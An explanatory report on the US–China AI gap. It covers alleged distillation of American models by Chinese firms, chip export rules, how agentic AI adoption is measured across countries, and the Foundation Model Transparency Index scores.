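On 8 September three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, made the most detailed accusation so far in an advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies also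 disputed DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, saying it omits the true cost of the distilled data. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the advisory calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The same month, Anthropic raised its own count to nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges.

According to The Korea Times, Beijing called the accusations unfounded, said many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. In the same article, the analyst Lizzi C. Lee called the accusations "still contested allegations". Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in making them because they compete with the accused companies. But Beijing's response defends distillation more than it denies it.

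Reuters provides the best evidence from outside the dispute. Its journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models train on the answers of ChatGPT and other American models, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*. The finding therefore does not depend on American companies' logs.

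None of this measures how much capability the companies gained. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports the agencies' claim that distillation has narrowed the performance gap. But counts of exchanges show only how much text a company collected, and the same text could improve its model a lot or very little, depending on what the model could already do. A proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled answers, and only the developers could do that at full scale.

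In September, Anthropic also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their own users' requests to Claude. If this is true, a test run through those companies' services could partly measure Claude. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro would not have this problem, because CAISI ran the weights on its own servers.

### Researchers

When people move, they take with them knowledge that never appears in papers, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run stable. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, both returned to China from the United States.

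Qian argues that such examples are unrepresentative. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, and researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. Leading Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and their shortage of chips makes it harder for researchers to try out ideas. DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

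Qian's figures are good evidence against a mass return. They are weaker evidence about the flow of knowledge, because a few people can bring a method with them, and DeepSeek made its progress with a small staff trained largely in China. Movement between countries probably explains little of the recent change in the gap, but the data cannot show how much knowledge the few who returned brought with them.

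### Chips and rented computing power

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Until late 2026 the controls applied to shipments, so a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips could rent time on them in a Southeast Asian data centre, as The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) explains. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

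The Commerce Department's new rule, released on 16 November 2026 and in force since the 19th, covers rented computing power. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes. The threshold is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips would need about seven months to perform the training computation that Epoch estimates for Kimi K2.5, so the limit leaves room for smaller jobs but not for training a flagship model at a competitive pace.

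A company might try to stay below the threshold by renting from several places. However, the rule adds up capacity across linked data centres, including sites that share workloads, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chips working together on one training run would presumably count as linked, but separate small rentals for post-training experiments might not.

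The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exemptions for American companies. The United States still allows limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under licence.

Press reports soon linked the restrictions to delays at two Chinese developers. The reports mix public facts with claims from unnamed sources.

| Claim | Basis |
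|---|---|
| Large rentals to Chinese companies need a licence from 19 November 2026 | Published rule |
| Some operators already providing such services need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue | Commerce Department guidance |
| Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, in late November | Z.ai's release |
| Z.ai had planned the larger GLM-5.5 for November | Two unnamed people |
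| GLM-5.5 could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later | One unnamed person |
| Moonshot's major releases could move from 6 months apart to 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing | One unnamed person |
| Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia | The Information's report; Moonshot declined to comment |

The rental rule is unlikely to have caused the delay so far, because GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule a week after the rule took effect, with almost three months left before the February deadline. Suppliers may have begun to pull back early, but the rental rule appears only in the forecasts. One of The Business Times' sources attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. According to the same report, Moonshot is distilling from Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to use. If these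 accounts are accurate, they are the strongest sign yet that distillation mattered, since blocking it slowed two companies.

The national gap depends on the best of several Chinese developers, so a delay at Moonshot would not necessarily widen it by the same amount. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while other developers combine Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors.

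Chinese chips are not yet an equal substitute for Nvidia's. DeepSeek postponed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT at up to 2 quadrillion operations a second, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. Huawei can partly compensate by linking more chips together, if it can make enough of them and they run reliably for months. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term but thinks the switch to domestic chips could later make Chinese developers less vulnerable to American restrictions.

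### Must followers converge?

Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, attributes China's progress to better algorithms and a strategy of "fast following". (Alibaba owns his newspaper, the South China Morning Post.) Some people go further and argue that followers must converge on the leader because copying is cheaper than discovery. The argument runs as follows:

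1. Reproducing an advance costs less than making it, because the follower already knows that it works.
2. Followers can learn what the leader did from its papers, its products or its former staff.
3. They have enough chips and skilled people to reproduce each advance before the leader has moved much further ahead.
4. So no leader can keep a large lead for long.

The claim about cost is the best supported. It fits Epoch's training estimates and a White House memo from April 2026. The memo said that distillation lets foreign developers release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But Chinese models have come much closer on exam questions than on long or unfamiliar tasks, so distillation may mainly reproduce the skills that are easiest to test.

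A leading developer can make it harder for followers to learn from its models by no longer publishing its methods, hiding its models' reasoning and restricting its best model to approved customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos. But one company cannot stop followers from learning from other developers' models. If Moonshot really did switch to Google's and Meta's models, the least protected model near the frontier determines how much followers can learn. Restricting access also reduces the revenue developers need to pay for chips.

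American policy most directly undermines the assumption that followers have enough chips. Moonshot had enough to release K3 in July 2026, but about a quarter of China's computing capacity may have been rented, and much of that capacity now depends on American licences.

Even if every premise is true, the argument doesn't show that the follower will catch up. A follower that copies each advance has to wait for the leader to make it, so it stays behind by however long copying takes. A fairly steady lag of about seven months is the expected result of this process. The follower would draw level only if it made discoveries of its own or the leader slowed down.

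The strongest objection is that AI may soon do much of the research that produces the next AI. A leader could then keep its best model in-house, use it to speed up its own work, and make the next advance before anyone has copied the last one. If American developers sped up from 14 to 21 ECI points a year while Chinese developers stayed at 14, an 8-point gap would grow to 15 points within a year, and the lag from about seven months to eight and a half.

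Developers behind the frontier would also use AI to do research, but with older models. If the speed-up depends mainly on the model's capability, a Chinese developer would get the same boost several months later, and the lag in months might barely change even as the gap in points grew. The rise from 6 to 14 points a year that came with reasoning models roughly followed this pattern, since DeepSeek had a competitive reasoning model within months of OpenAI's first. If the speed-up depends mainly on having enough chips to run the experiments that the AI proposes, the developer with more chips would extend its lead in months as well as in points, and export controls would matter more than they do now.

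Public measurements might miss the beginning of such a divergence. Epoch notes that leading developers do not always release their most capable models. An unreleased model has no ECI score, and competitors cannot distil its answers.

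## How the spread of agentic tools is measured

What a country gains from AI depends on how good its best models are, how many of its people use AI and what work they give it. Figures on use are harder to compare than benchmark scores. Microsoft estimates that the share of the world's working-age people who use generative AI rose from 16.3% in late 2025 to 17.8% in early 2026. The number of code changes that AI agents proposed each month on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software code, rose from 83,000 to 2.3 million in the ten months to March 2026. These figures suggest very different rates of growth, and neither counts the people who use agentic tools.

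### Four meanings of adoption

Adoption figures mix at least four things:

- *Trying* generative AI means having used it at least once, either ever or within some period.
- *Regular use* means coming back to it every week or every day.
- *Agentic use* means using a product in which the model takes several steps with software tools towards a goal.
- *Delegation* means handing over a piece of work and checking the result, without supervising each step.

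Someone who once asked ChatGPT for a birthday poem has tried generative AI. A programmer who keeps Claude Code open all day but approves every command regularly uses an agentic tool but delegates very little. Delegation is a property of a task, since the same programmer may watch one job closely and leave another to run overnight. It may not involve a user in the ordinary sense. An agent that a company sets up to sort its invoices can handle thousands a week while no employee ever opens an AI product.

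Different meanings of AI "use" are easily confused. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) described Microsoft's figures as showing how many people use AI daily, but Microsoft counts anyone who used it at all during the period.

Chatbots that search the web are hard to classify. If a user asks for tomorrow's weather, the chatbot may run one search, read the result and answer. Calling that agentic would count nearly every chatbot user as an agent user. If the user asks it to compare ten suppliers, the same chatbot may run forty searches, choosing each one based on the previous results. This fits the definition, even though the chatbot changes nothing outside the conversation. The useful test is whether the model repeatedly chooses its next step based on the results of the previous one. A developer can apply this test by counting tool calls in its logs, but outsiders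 can't apply it if they know only that somebody visited the website.

A code editor that runs tests automatically may or may not be an agentic tool. Some editors rerun a project's tests whenever the programmer saves a file, which is ordinary automation because no model decides anything. If a model writes a change, runs the tests, reads the failures and tries again until they pass, the editor is an agentic tool. Whether the programmer has delegated the work is a separate question. She has delegated it if she describes the bug and reviews only the finished change, but not if she approves each edit.

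Products can also become agentic over time. GitHub Copilot began by suggesting code as the programmer typed and now includes agents that complete whole tasks, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). A rising number of Copilot users therefore doesn't show how many use the agents.

### Surveys of firms

The simplest method is to ask companies. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind Microsoft's country figures, cites McKinsey's 2025 survey, in which 78% of companies used AI in at least one business function. The paper also gives a figure of 78% for organisations worldwide in 2024, up from 55% in 2023. A company counts if just one function uses any kind of AI, so this measure is similar to counting people who have tried AI.

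Measured AI use depends as much on who is counted as on what they are asked. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, 990 have ten employees each and ten have a thousand each. If 10% of the small firms and 80% of the large ones use AI, then 107 firms use it, or 11%. Those 107 firms employ 45% of all workers. A survey that reaches mostly large firms will report something closer to 80%. The US Census Bureau surveys American businesses of all sizes, most of them small, so its results are not comparable with those of a survey of mostly large companies. None of these percentages is the share of workers who use AI, which could be much lower than 45% if only one team in each large firm uses it.

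Surveys can ask about agents directly, but the answers depend on what respondents think the word means. Software companies sell many kinds of products as "agents", including chatbots that only answer questions. The manager who fills in the survey may also not know that staff use AI through personal accounts.

Surveys from different countries are also hard to compare. China's official internet agency, the China Internet Network Information Centre (CNNIC), found that more than 30% of large manufacturing companies used AI in the first half of 2026, according to the Turkish magazine Ekonomist's *Çin yapay zekada hız kesmiyor*. The gap between that figure and McKinsey's 78% doesn't show that Chinese companies are behind, because McKinsey's figure covers companies in general and "AI" could include anything from a chatbot to a camera that spots faulty parts.

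### Usage logs

Developers' logs are the best evidence of agentic use and delegation because they record what people do with the products. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) used logs from OpenAI's Codex to study who adopts it, which tasks they give it and how deeply they use it. Automated classifiers sorted the activity, so the researchers didn't have to read the messages. Logs can also record how long an agent worked between two human messages, which is about as close as anyone can get to observing delegation.

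The study covers individual users, organisations and OpenAI's own staff. It qualifies its findings about the staff, who know the models well, face no usage limits and share tips with one another. Many of them also work on the systems themselves. The study treats their use as a possible preview of agentic work once the obstacles to adoption are small. That seems reasonable for software companies, but a hospital or a bank has other obstacles, such as rules on patient data or the cost of a wrong payment, that will not disappear just because the models get cheaper and staff learn to use them.

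Each developer measures use as a share of its own users or traffic. Anthropic's Economic Index, which classifies conversations with Claude, is informative about Claude's users but offers little evidence about people who use other products. Research on Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity with a built-in agent that can carry out tasks on websites, has the same limitation. *How are AI agents used* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that people use Comet's agent mostly in knowledge-intensive occupations. It also reports that studies of claude.ai, ChatGPT and Perplexity all found more use in countries with a higher GDP per person. All three platforms are American, and there is little evidence about Chinese ones.

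Companies also publish figures from their logs without publishing the logs, and they often report growth without the starting number. According to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reported in October 2026 that the number of Copilot customers consuming credits through usage-based billing had grown by more than 75% in a quarter, and that credit consumption from GitHub's agentic features had more than doubled. Without the starting number, 75% growth could mean a few hundred extra customers or a hundred thousand. Later figures will be even harder to interpret because Microsoft plans to switch usage-based billing on by default for eligible services under one of its Copilot licences, so the number of customers billed this way could jump without anyone changing how they work.

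MarketBeat's *Microsoft’s Copilot Daily Users Surge 5-Fold as Outage Hits Cloud Metric* reports that Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, gave an absolute number of more than 50 million agents under management on the company's Agent 365 platform. But this figure counts agents, and one employee can create dozens. An agent that has done nothing for months may also still be under management.

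### Traces in public code

Agents that write software leave traces that anyone can count. On GitHub, programmers propose changes to a project by opening pull requests, which the project's maintainers can accept or reject. Some coding agents open pull requests under their own names or add a label. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, counted 83,000 pull requests associated with agents in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026, so the number doubled about every two months.

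There is no matching total for the 2.3 million figure, so it can't be turned into the agents' share of the work. GitHub also recorded 380 million "pushes" (uploads of code changes) in the first quarter of 2026, or about 127 million a month, 78% more than a year earlier. Dividing 2.3 million by 127 million gives about 2%, but this doesn't measure the agents' share, since one pull request can contain many pushes and many pushes never become part of a pull request.

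The count misses agents that leave no mark, such as one that a programmer runs on her own computer before uploading the result under her own name. Microsoft acknowledges that the count captures only a fraction of AI-assisted work. The count can also exaggerate the number of people involved, because one person can start fifty agents in an afternoon. Microsoft describes the counted pull requests in its text as merged, meaning that maintainers accepted them, but the label on its chart covers all pull requests associated with agents. The difference matters if the figure is used as evidence of useful work, because a rejected change takes the maintainers' time and adds nothing to the software.

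Agentic adoption can also be measured from the configurations that tell agents what job to do. *Who Delegates to AI* (2026) used configurations on GitHub to build an index of adoption for each occupation. Better-paid occupations scored higher, but those that require a master's degree or more scored lower than those that require a bachelor's. In the regression comparing the two effects, the most educated group's lower score offset the effect of a wage about 2.4 times as high. Whether current AI tools can do an occupation's tasks mattered more than pay or education, and controlling for it weakened the effect of pay.

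These results may partly reflect who uses GitHub. Lawyers and doctors, who need advanced degrees, seldom publish anything there, so their occupations could score low even if they used agents heavily. A configuration also shows only that somebody set an agent up for a task, not how often the agent ran or whether anybody was watching.

### Connection software and tokens

An agent needs a connection to other software to do anything outside its own conversation. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for such connections. A developer can publish a small program with one or more tools, for example to read a calendar or send an email, that any agent supporting the standard can use. *How are AI agents used* examined 177,000 of these tools to find out in which fields and countries people use agents.

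The study separates tools for perception, reasoning and action. The mix gives some idea of what people are letting agents do, because a tool that sends an email changes something in the world, while one that reads a calendar does not. But it still measures what agents could do, since a published tool may have no users.

Downloads of connection software come a little closer to measuring use, but they can overcount or undercount it. Companies' build systems often download the same package each time they assemble a product, so one customer can account for thousands of downloads. A package that a company downloads once and copies to all its servers counts only once. Download counts also exclude tools that companies write for themselves and never publish, as well as agents that type commands directly instead of using MCP. The study also examines what fraction of the tools AI agents helped to create.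 If that fraction is large, the number of tools can grow quickly without any more people using agents.

Token counts measure the volume of text that models process. Outsiders can get them from routing services such as OpenRouter, which pass a developer's requests to the model the developer picks. Token counts are a good measure of heavy use but a very poor measure of the number of users. If 100 people each ask a chatbot 20 questions, and each question and its answer total 1,000 tokens, they use two million tokens. One programmer working on one bug also uses two million tokens if their agent takes 40 steps and rereads 50,000 tokens of code at each step.

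Any share is a percentage of the router's own traffic, which leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT's app or buys directly from Anthropic and probably gives extra weight to programmers who like to compare models and prices. According to Ekonomist, the Chinese agency's report noted that Chinese teams had developed the top six models in a global usage ranking. If that ranking counts tokens on a router, it could be accurate and still be poor evidence of which models most people use. The data company Xsignal counted 1.26 billion monthly ChatGPT users in June 2026, as reported in Huxiu's *Xsignal发布2026年上半年全球AI应用发展分析报告* (2026).

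### How Microsoft estimates each country's share

Comparing countries requires a method that works the same way in all of them, and Microsoft's covers 147 economies. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a period. Misra and colleagues summarise it in one formula:

AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

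The calculation starts with telemetry, the usage data that Windows computers and tablets send to Microsoft unless their owners opt out. According to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), the data comes from more than a billion devices. Microsoft counts anyone who made at least one visit to any of 19 AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and its own Copilot. It leaves out users with less than 90 minutes of activity in a month. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that the 90 minutes include all activity, not just time spent on AI. This filter removes rarely used computers, which would otherwise lower the share.

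When a country's opt-in rate for data sharing is low, Microsoft moves its estimated share of AI users towards the global share. If the opt-in rate is half the global average, the country's own figure and the global share each get half the weight. For example, if 50% of the remaining users in such a country visited an AI tool and the global share is 30%, the country's estimate becomes 40%. Misra and colleagues made this adjustment mainly because most users in parts of Europe opt out. It makes the estimates more stable, but it understates use in European countries that have a low opt-in rate and unusually high use.

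Next comes the correction for devices. Microsoft divides the number of active Windows devices by Windows' share of the market to estimate the number of desktop devices of all brands, and divides that by the working-age population. It doesn't use the resulting ratio directly. It rescales it so that the country with the fewest devices per person gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1:

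device factor = 0.9 × (ratio − lowest ratio) / (90th-percentile ratio − lowest ratio) + 0.1

If the lowest ratio is 0.1 devices per person, the 90th percentile is 1.1 and the example country has 0.6, its factor is 0.55. Multiplying 40% by 0.55 gives 22%, the estimated share of people who use AI on a desktop device. The formula treats 0.55 as the share of people who have a device, but it is the country's position relative to other countries. The final percentages are therefore better for ranking countries than for estimating the actual share of people who use AI.

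Microsoft then adds phone use. It takes the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic from the analytics company StatCounter and assumes that AI use follows the same ratio. If a country's ratio is more than 1.8 times the regional average, Microsoft uses the average instead. The example country has equal traffic on both, so the estimate for AI use on phones is also 22%. Adding the two gives 44%, but this double-counts people who use AI on both. Microsoft assumes that using AI on a computer makes a person neither more nor less likely to use it on a phone, so the overlap is 22% of 22%, or about 5%. Subtracting this gives a final estimate of 39%.

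That assumption is almost certainly wrong, because people who use AI on one device are more likely to use it on another. Misra and colleagues acknowledge this and expect a slight overestimate, but in this example it could be larger. If half of the phone users also used AI on a computer, the correct figure would be 33%, and if all of them did, it would be 22%.

Microsoft's reports also list internet penetration among the corrections, although the published formula has no separate term for it. The denominator includes people without internet access, and the formula accounts for them indirectly, through the device factor and mobile traffic. The World Bank's estimates cover only internet users. If half of a country's population is online and a fifth of those people use AI, a World Bank-style estimate would be 20%, while the share of the whole population would be 10%.

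Microsoft groups countries with too little data and gives each the regional value, so some of the 147 figures are not separate estimates. In its table for the second half of 2025, Nigeria, Ghana, Mali and nine other West African countries all have 9.3%.

### The rankings since 2025

Microsoft has published four rounds of estimates. The figures below come from its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), its report for early 2026, and two articles on the September 2026 edition, ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* and Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18*.

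| Economy | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| Ireland | 41.7% | 44.6% | 48.4% | 49.9% |
| France | 40.9% | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| Norway | 45.3% | 46.4% | 48.6% | 49.4% |
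| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% (23rd) | 28.3% (24th) | 31.3% (21st) | 33.0% (21st) |

The United States' share rose by 1.7 percentage points in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 1.0 for the world. MediaPost's headline described the country as stalling, but that is true only of its rank. South Korea gained most, moving from 25th place to 12th in a year. Microsoft attributes the early part of that rise to government policy, models that had become much better at Korean, and a craze for ChatGPT images in the style of Studio Ghibli.

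China's share was 15.4% in the first half of 2025 and 16.3% in the second, the same as the world average and far below the American figure. The next edition will track more services, and ETN reports that Microsoft expects this to raise China's rate in particular.

Richer countries generally have higher shares. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between a country's share and its GDP per person, though the United States and Denmark were below the level expected from their incomes. Part of that correlation comes from the method, because rich countries have more computers per person and the device factor can vary tenfold. Two countries whose computer owners were equally likely to use AI would have very different shares if one had far fewer computers per person.

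All of these figures measure the use of generative AI rather than agents specifically, so a country could double its agentic use without moving in the table. The United Arab Emirates wants AI agents to deliver half of its federal government services within two years and plans to train 80,000 federal employees in agentic AI, according to The National's *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (2026). Even if the plan succeeds, it may barely affect the 73.3%, because a civil servant who visits ChatGPT once already counts as much as one who runs agents all day. The measure also leaves out AI features inside other software, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), so it would probably miss a programmer whose only AI tool is an agent built into her code editor.

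### High on one measure, low on another

In the second half of 2025, the United States ranked 24th on Microsoft's measure, behind Poland and Taiwan. That rank is compatible with the country being the largest market for paid ChatGPT subscriptions and, according to *How are AI agents used*, the source of half of all OpenRouter usage.

Population explains much of the difference. The United States has roughly 220 million people aged 15 to 64, and 28.3% of them, about 62 million, use AI. The Emirates, in first place, has around 11 million residents. Even if all of them used AI, the United States would have more than five times as many users.

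The United States has only about 4% of the world's people, so population alone doesn't explain its share of OpenRouter tokens. More intensive use probably explains the rest. A country with many software companies can have a fairly modest share of people who use AI and a very large share of the world's heavy use, since one programmer's agents can consume as many tokens as a hundred casual users. OpenRouter is also an American service, which must raise the American share somewhat. Still, token counts are more useful for seeing where agents are doing work, while the 24th-place ranking is a better guide to how familiar ordinary people are with AI.

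### China and models that firms run themselves

Microsoft's 16.3% for China is almost certainly far too low. China has a little under a billion people aged 15 to 64, so that share implies about 160 million users. CNNIC counted 602 million at the end of 2025 and more than 700 million by June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million*. CNNIC's count isn't limited to working-age people, but practically every child and pensioner in China would have to be a user to make up the difference.

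CNNIC is a state body in a country that has made AI a priority, so some caution about its number is sensible, but private estimates are also high. Huxiu cites Xsignal's estimates that Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, had 468 million monthly users in June 2026 and Alibaba's Qianwen had 180 million. Many people presumably use both, but Doubao alone has about three times as many users as Microsoft's figure implies.

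Doubao is not among the 19 tools that Microsoft tracks, according to Our World in Data. This is probably the largest cause of the undercount. Misra and colleagues warn that their telemetry is limited in Russia and Iran, and partly in China. Xsignal found that growth in China was heavily concentrated in phone apps, while elsewhere apps and websites grew more evenly. Extrapolating from Windows computers, on the assumption that AI use is split between phones and computers in the same way as other web traffic, will underestimate AI use in a country where people use it mostly on their phones.

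The same gap probably also distorts Microsoft's figure of 89% for DeepSeek's market share in China. If that is a share among the tracked tools, it leaves out the country's most popular chatbot.

China has nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people, so if its true share is about 50%, correcting the list would raise Microsoft's world average by roughly six points and place China alongside Ireland and France. When Microsoft adds more Chinese services, its next edition may therefore show a sudden rise in Chinese adoption, most of which happened earlier.

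None of this shows how many people in China use agents. About 76% of AI users there use it mainly for questions and answers, according to the report covered by The Straits Times, although the use of AI assistants and office productivity tools more than doubled in a year. Xsignal found that most of the growth in China came from chatbots and image generators, while office and research tools accounted for more of the growth abroad. This suggests that China may rank higher on trying AI than on using agents, but the evidence is weak because Xsignal counts users of apps and websites, and many agents run inside companies' own systems.

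Usage logs from American developers can't reliably measure how widely agentic tools are used in China. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services there, and people who get around the restriction usually appear to be in another country. A low score for China in Anthropic's data therefore reflects Anthropic's rules more than any lack of interest among Chinese users.

Most of these methods miss models that firms run themselves, whatever the country. A German bank might download the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, install the model on its own servers and use it to run agents that check loan applications. Moonshot would receive no logs, the bank's staff would visit none of the tracked websites, no tokens would pass through a router, and the code would stay in a private repository. The only public trace may be one download from Hugging Face, which looks the same as a student's. Only a survey could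 detect the bank's agents, and only if someone who knew about them was asked the right question. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the counts probably underestimate the use of Chinese models both inside and outside China.

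## What developers disclose and how transparency is scored

Releasing a model's weights is separate from disclosing how the model was trained or tested. A bank that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers has all the weights but cannot tell which documents Moonshot trained it on. OpenAI did not release the weights of o3, but users could find out which outside groups it had hired to look for dangerous abilities.

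### Four kinds of openness

A developer can publish a model's weights without explaining the model. Meta released Llama 4's weights in 2025 without a technical report, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

A developer can publish documentation of how a model was made, tested and used while keeping its weights closed. Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, does this with its Palmyra X5 model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Writer has disclosed how much computing power, energy and water the final training run took, and a cost of about $7–8 million.

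Developers can let chosen outside groups examine a model, sometimes before its release. OpenAI named the outside evaluators it had contracted for o3, but did not disclose the size of the training data, the computing power used or the model's architecture.

Visible reasoning means users can read the text a model generates before its answer. DeepSeek-R1 shows this text, while o3 showed only a summary. R1 also has downloadable weights, but a closed model can show its reasoning too, as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in early 2025. The text helps users spot mistakes, though it may not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer. Competitors can also use it to train their own models, a practice called distillation.

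Even developers that publish weights rarely share everything needed to rebuild a model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, and none includes the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires. Fully open releases such as Olmo 3 are the exception. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), Stanford's AI Index found that access through a developer's API was the most common form of release in 2025 and that few developers shared their training code.

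### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The best-known attempt to score disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. "Foundation model" is their term for a general-purpose model that others build on. The index mostly measures documentation. The researchers have published it in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025.

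To score transparency, researchers start with 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 "upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its architecture, abilities, risks and release. The remaining 36 are "downstream" and cover who uses the model, under what rules, and what the developer does when something goes wrong. Because every indicator counts the same, the acquisition of training data, with 12 indicators, has 12 times the weight of whistleblower protection, which has one.

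Next, the researchers ask developers to report on their flagship models. They contacted 23 companies for the 2025 edition, and seven agreed. Each had four weeks, or up to six on request, to address all 100 indicators. One company that declined said it was not an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

The researchers wrote reports for six important developers that had not submitted one: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. They searched public documents by hand and also used an AI agent built on Claude 4. On average, the agent found material that people had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed material that people had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant documents that looked relevant, so the researchers checked everything it found.

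Two researchers then score every indicator independently. In 2025 they disagreed on 138 of 1,300 decisions and settled those by discussion. Each company receives its scores with the reasons for them and has a week to reply. Companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on an average of 19 indicators, which raised the average score by almost ten points, about a quarter of the final average. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into the process.

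A developer can also earn a point without disclosing the fact in question. If it rents its computers and doesn't know how much energy they used, it gets the point for saying so and naming the company that does know. The index awards points for disclosure without checking a company's statements against its internal records.

### The scores

The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025 (rounded to 41 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025)). The table shows every company in the 2025 edition, with some earlier scores calculated from the changes that Wan and colleagues report.

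| Developer | Country | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | United States | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | United States | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Israel | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | United States | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | United States | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | United States | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | United States | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | China | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | United States | 54 | 60 | 31 |
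| Alibaba | China | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | France | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | United States | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | United States | – | – | 14 |

IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition. IBM earned every upstream point, and it is the only company that gives outsiders such as auditors access to its training data. At the other end, xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks.

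Developers with open-weight flagship models scored higher on average than those with closed ones, but only because of IBM and AI21 Labs. The five open-weight developers averaged 50 and the eight closed developers averaged 35. The other three open-weight developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30.

The 2025 edition still seems to be the latest, since Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported its results on 13 October 2026 without mentioning a newer one. The scores therefore describe models such as o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, which their developers have long since replaced. No company received more than a C+ in a more recent index, which the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). But that index grades safety practices, so a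 low grade doesn't necessarily mean that a company disclosed little.

### Has transparency declined?

The researchers changed which companies they scored, what they asked and, for some companies, who wrote the report, so the fall from 58 to 40 does not necessarily mean that transparency collapsed.

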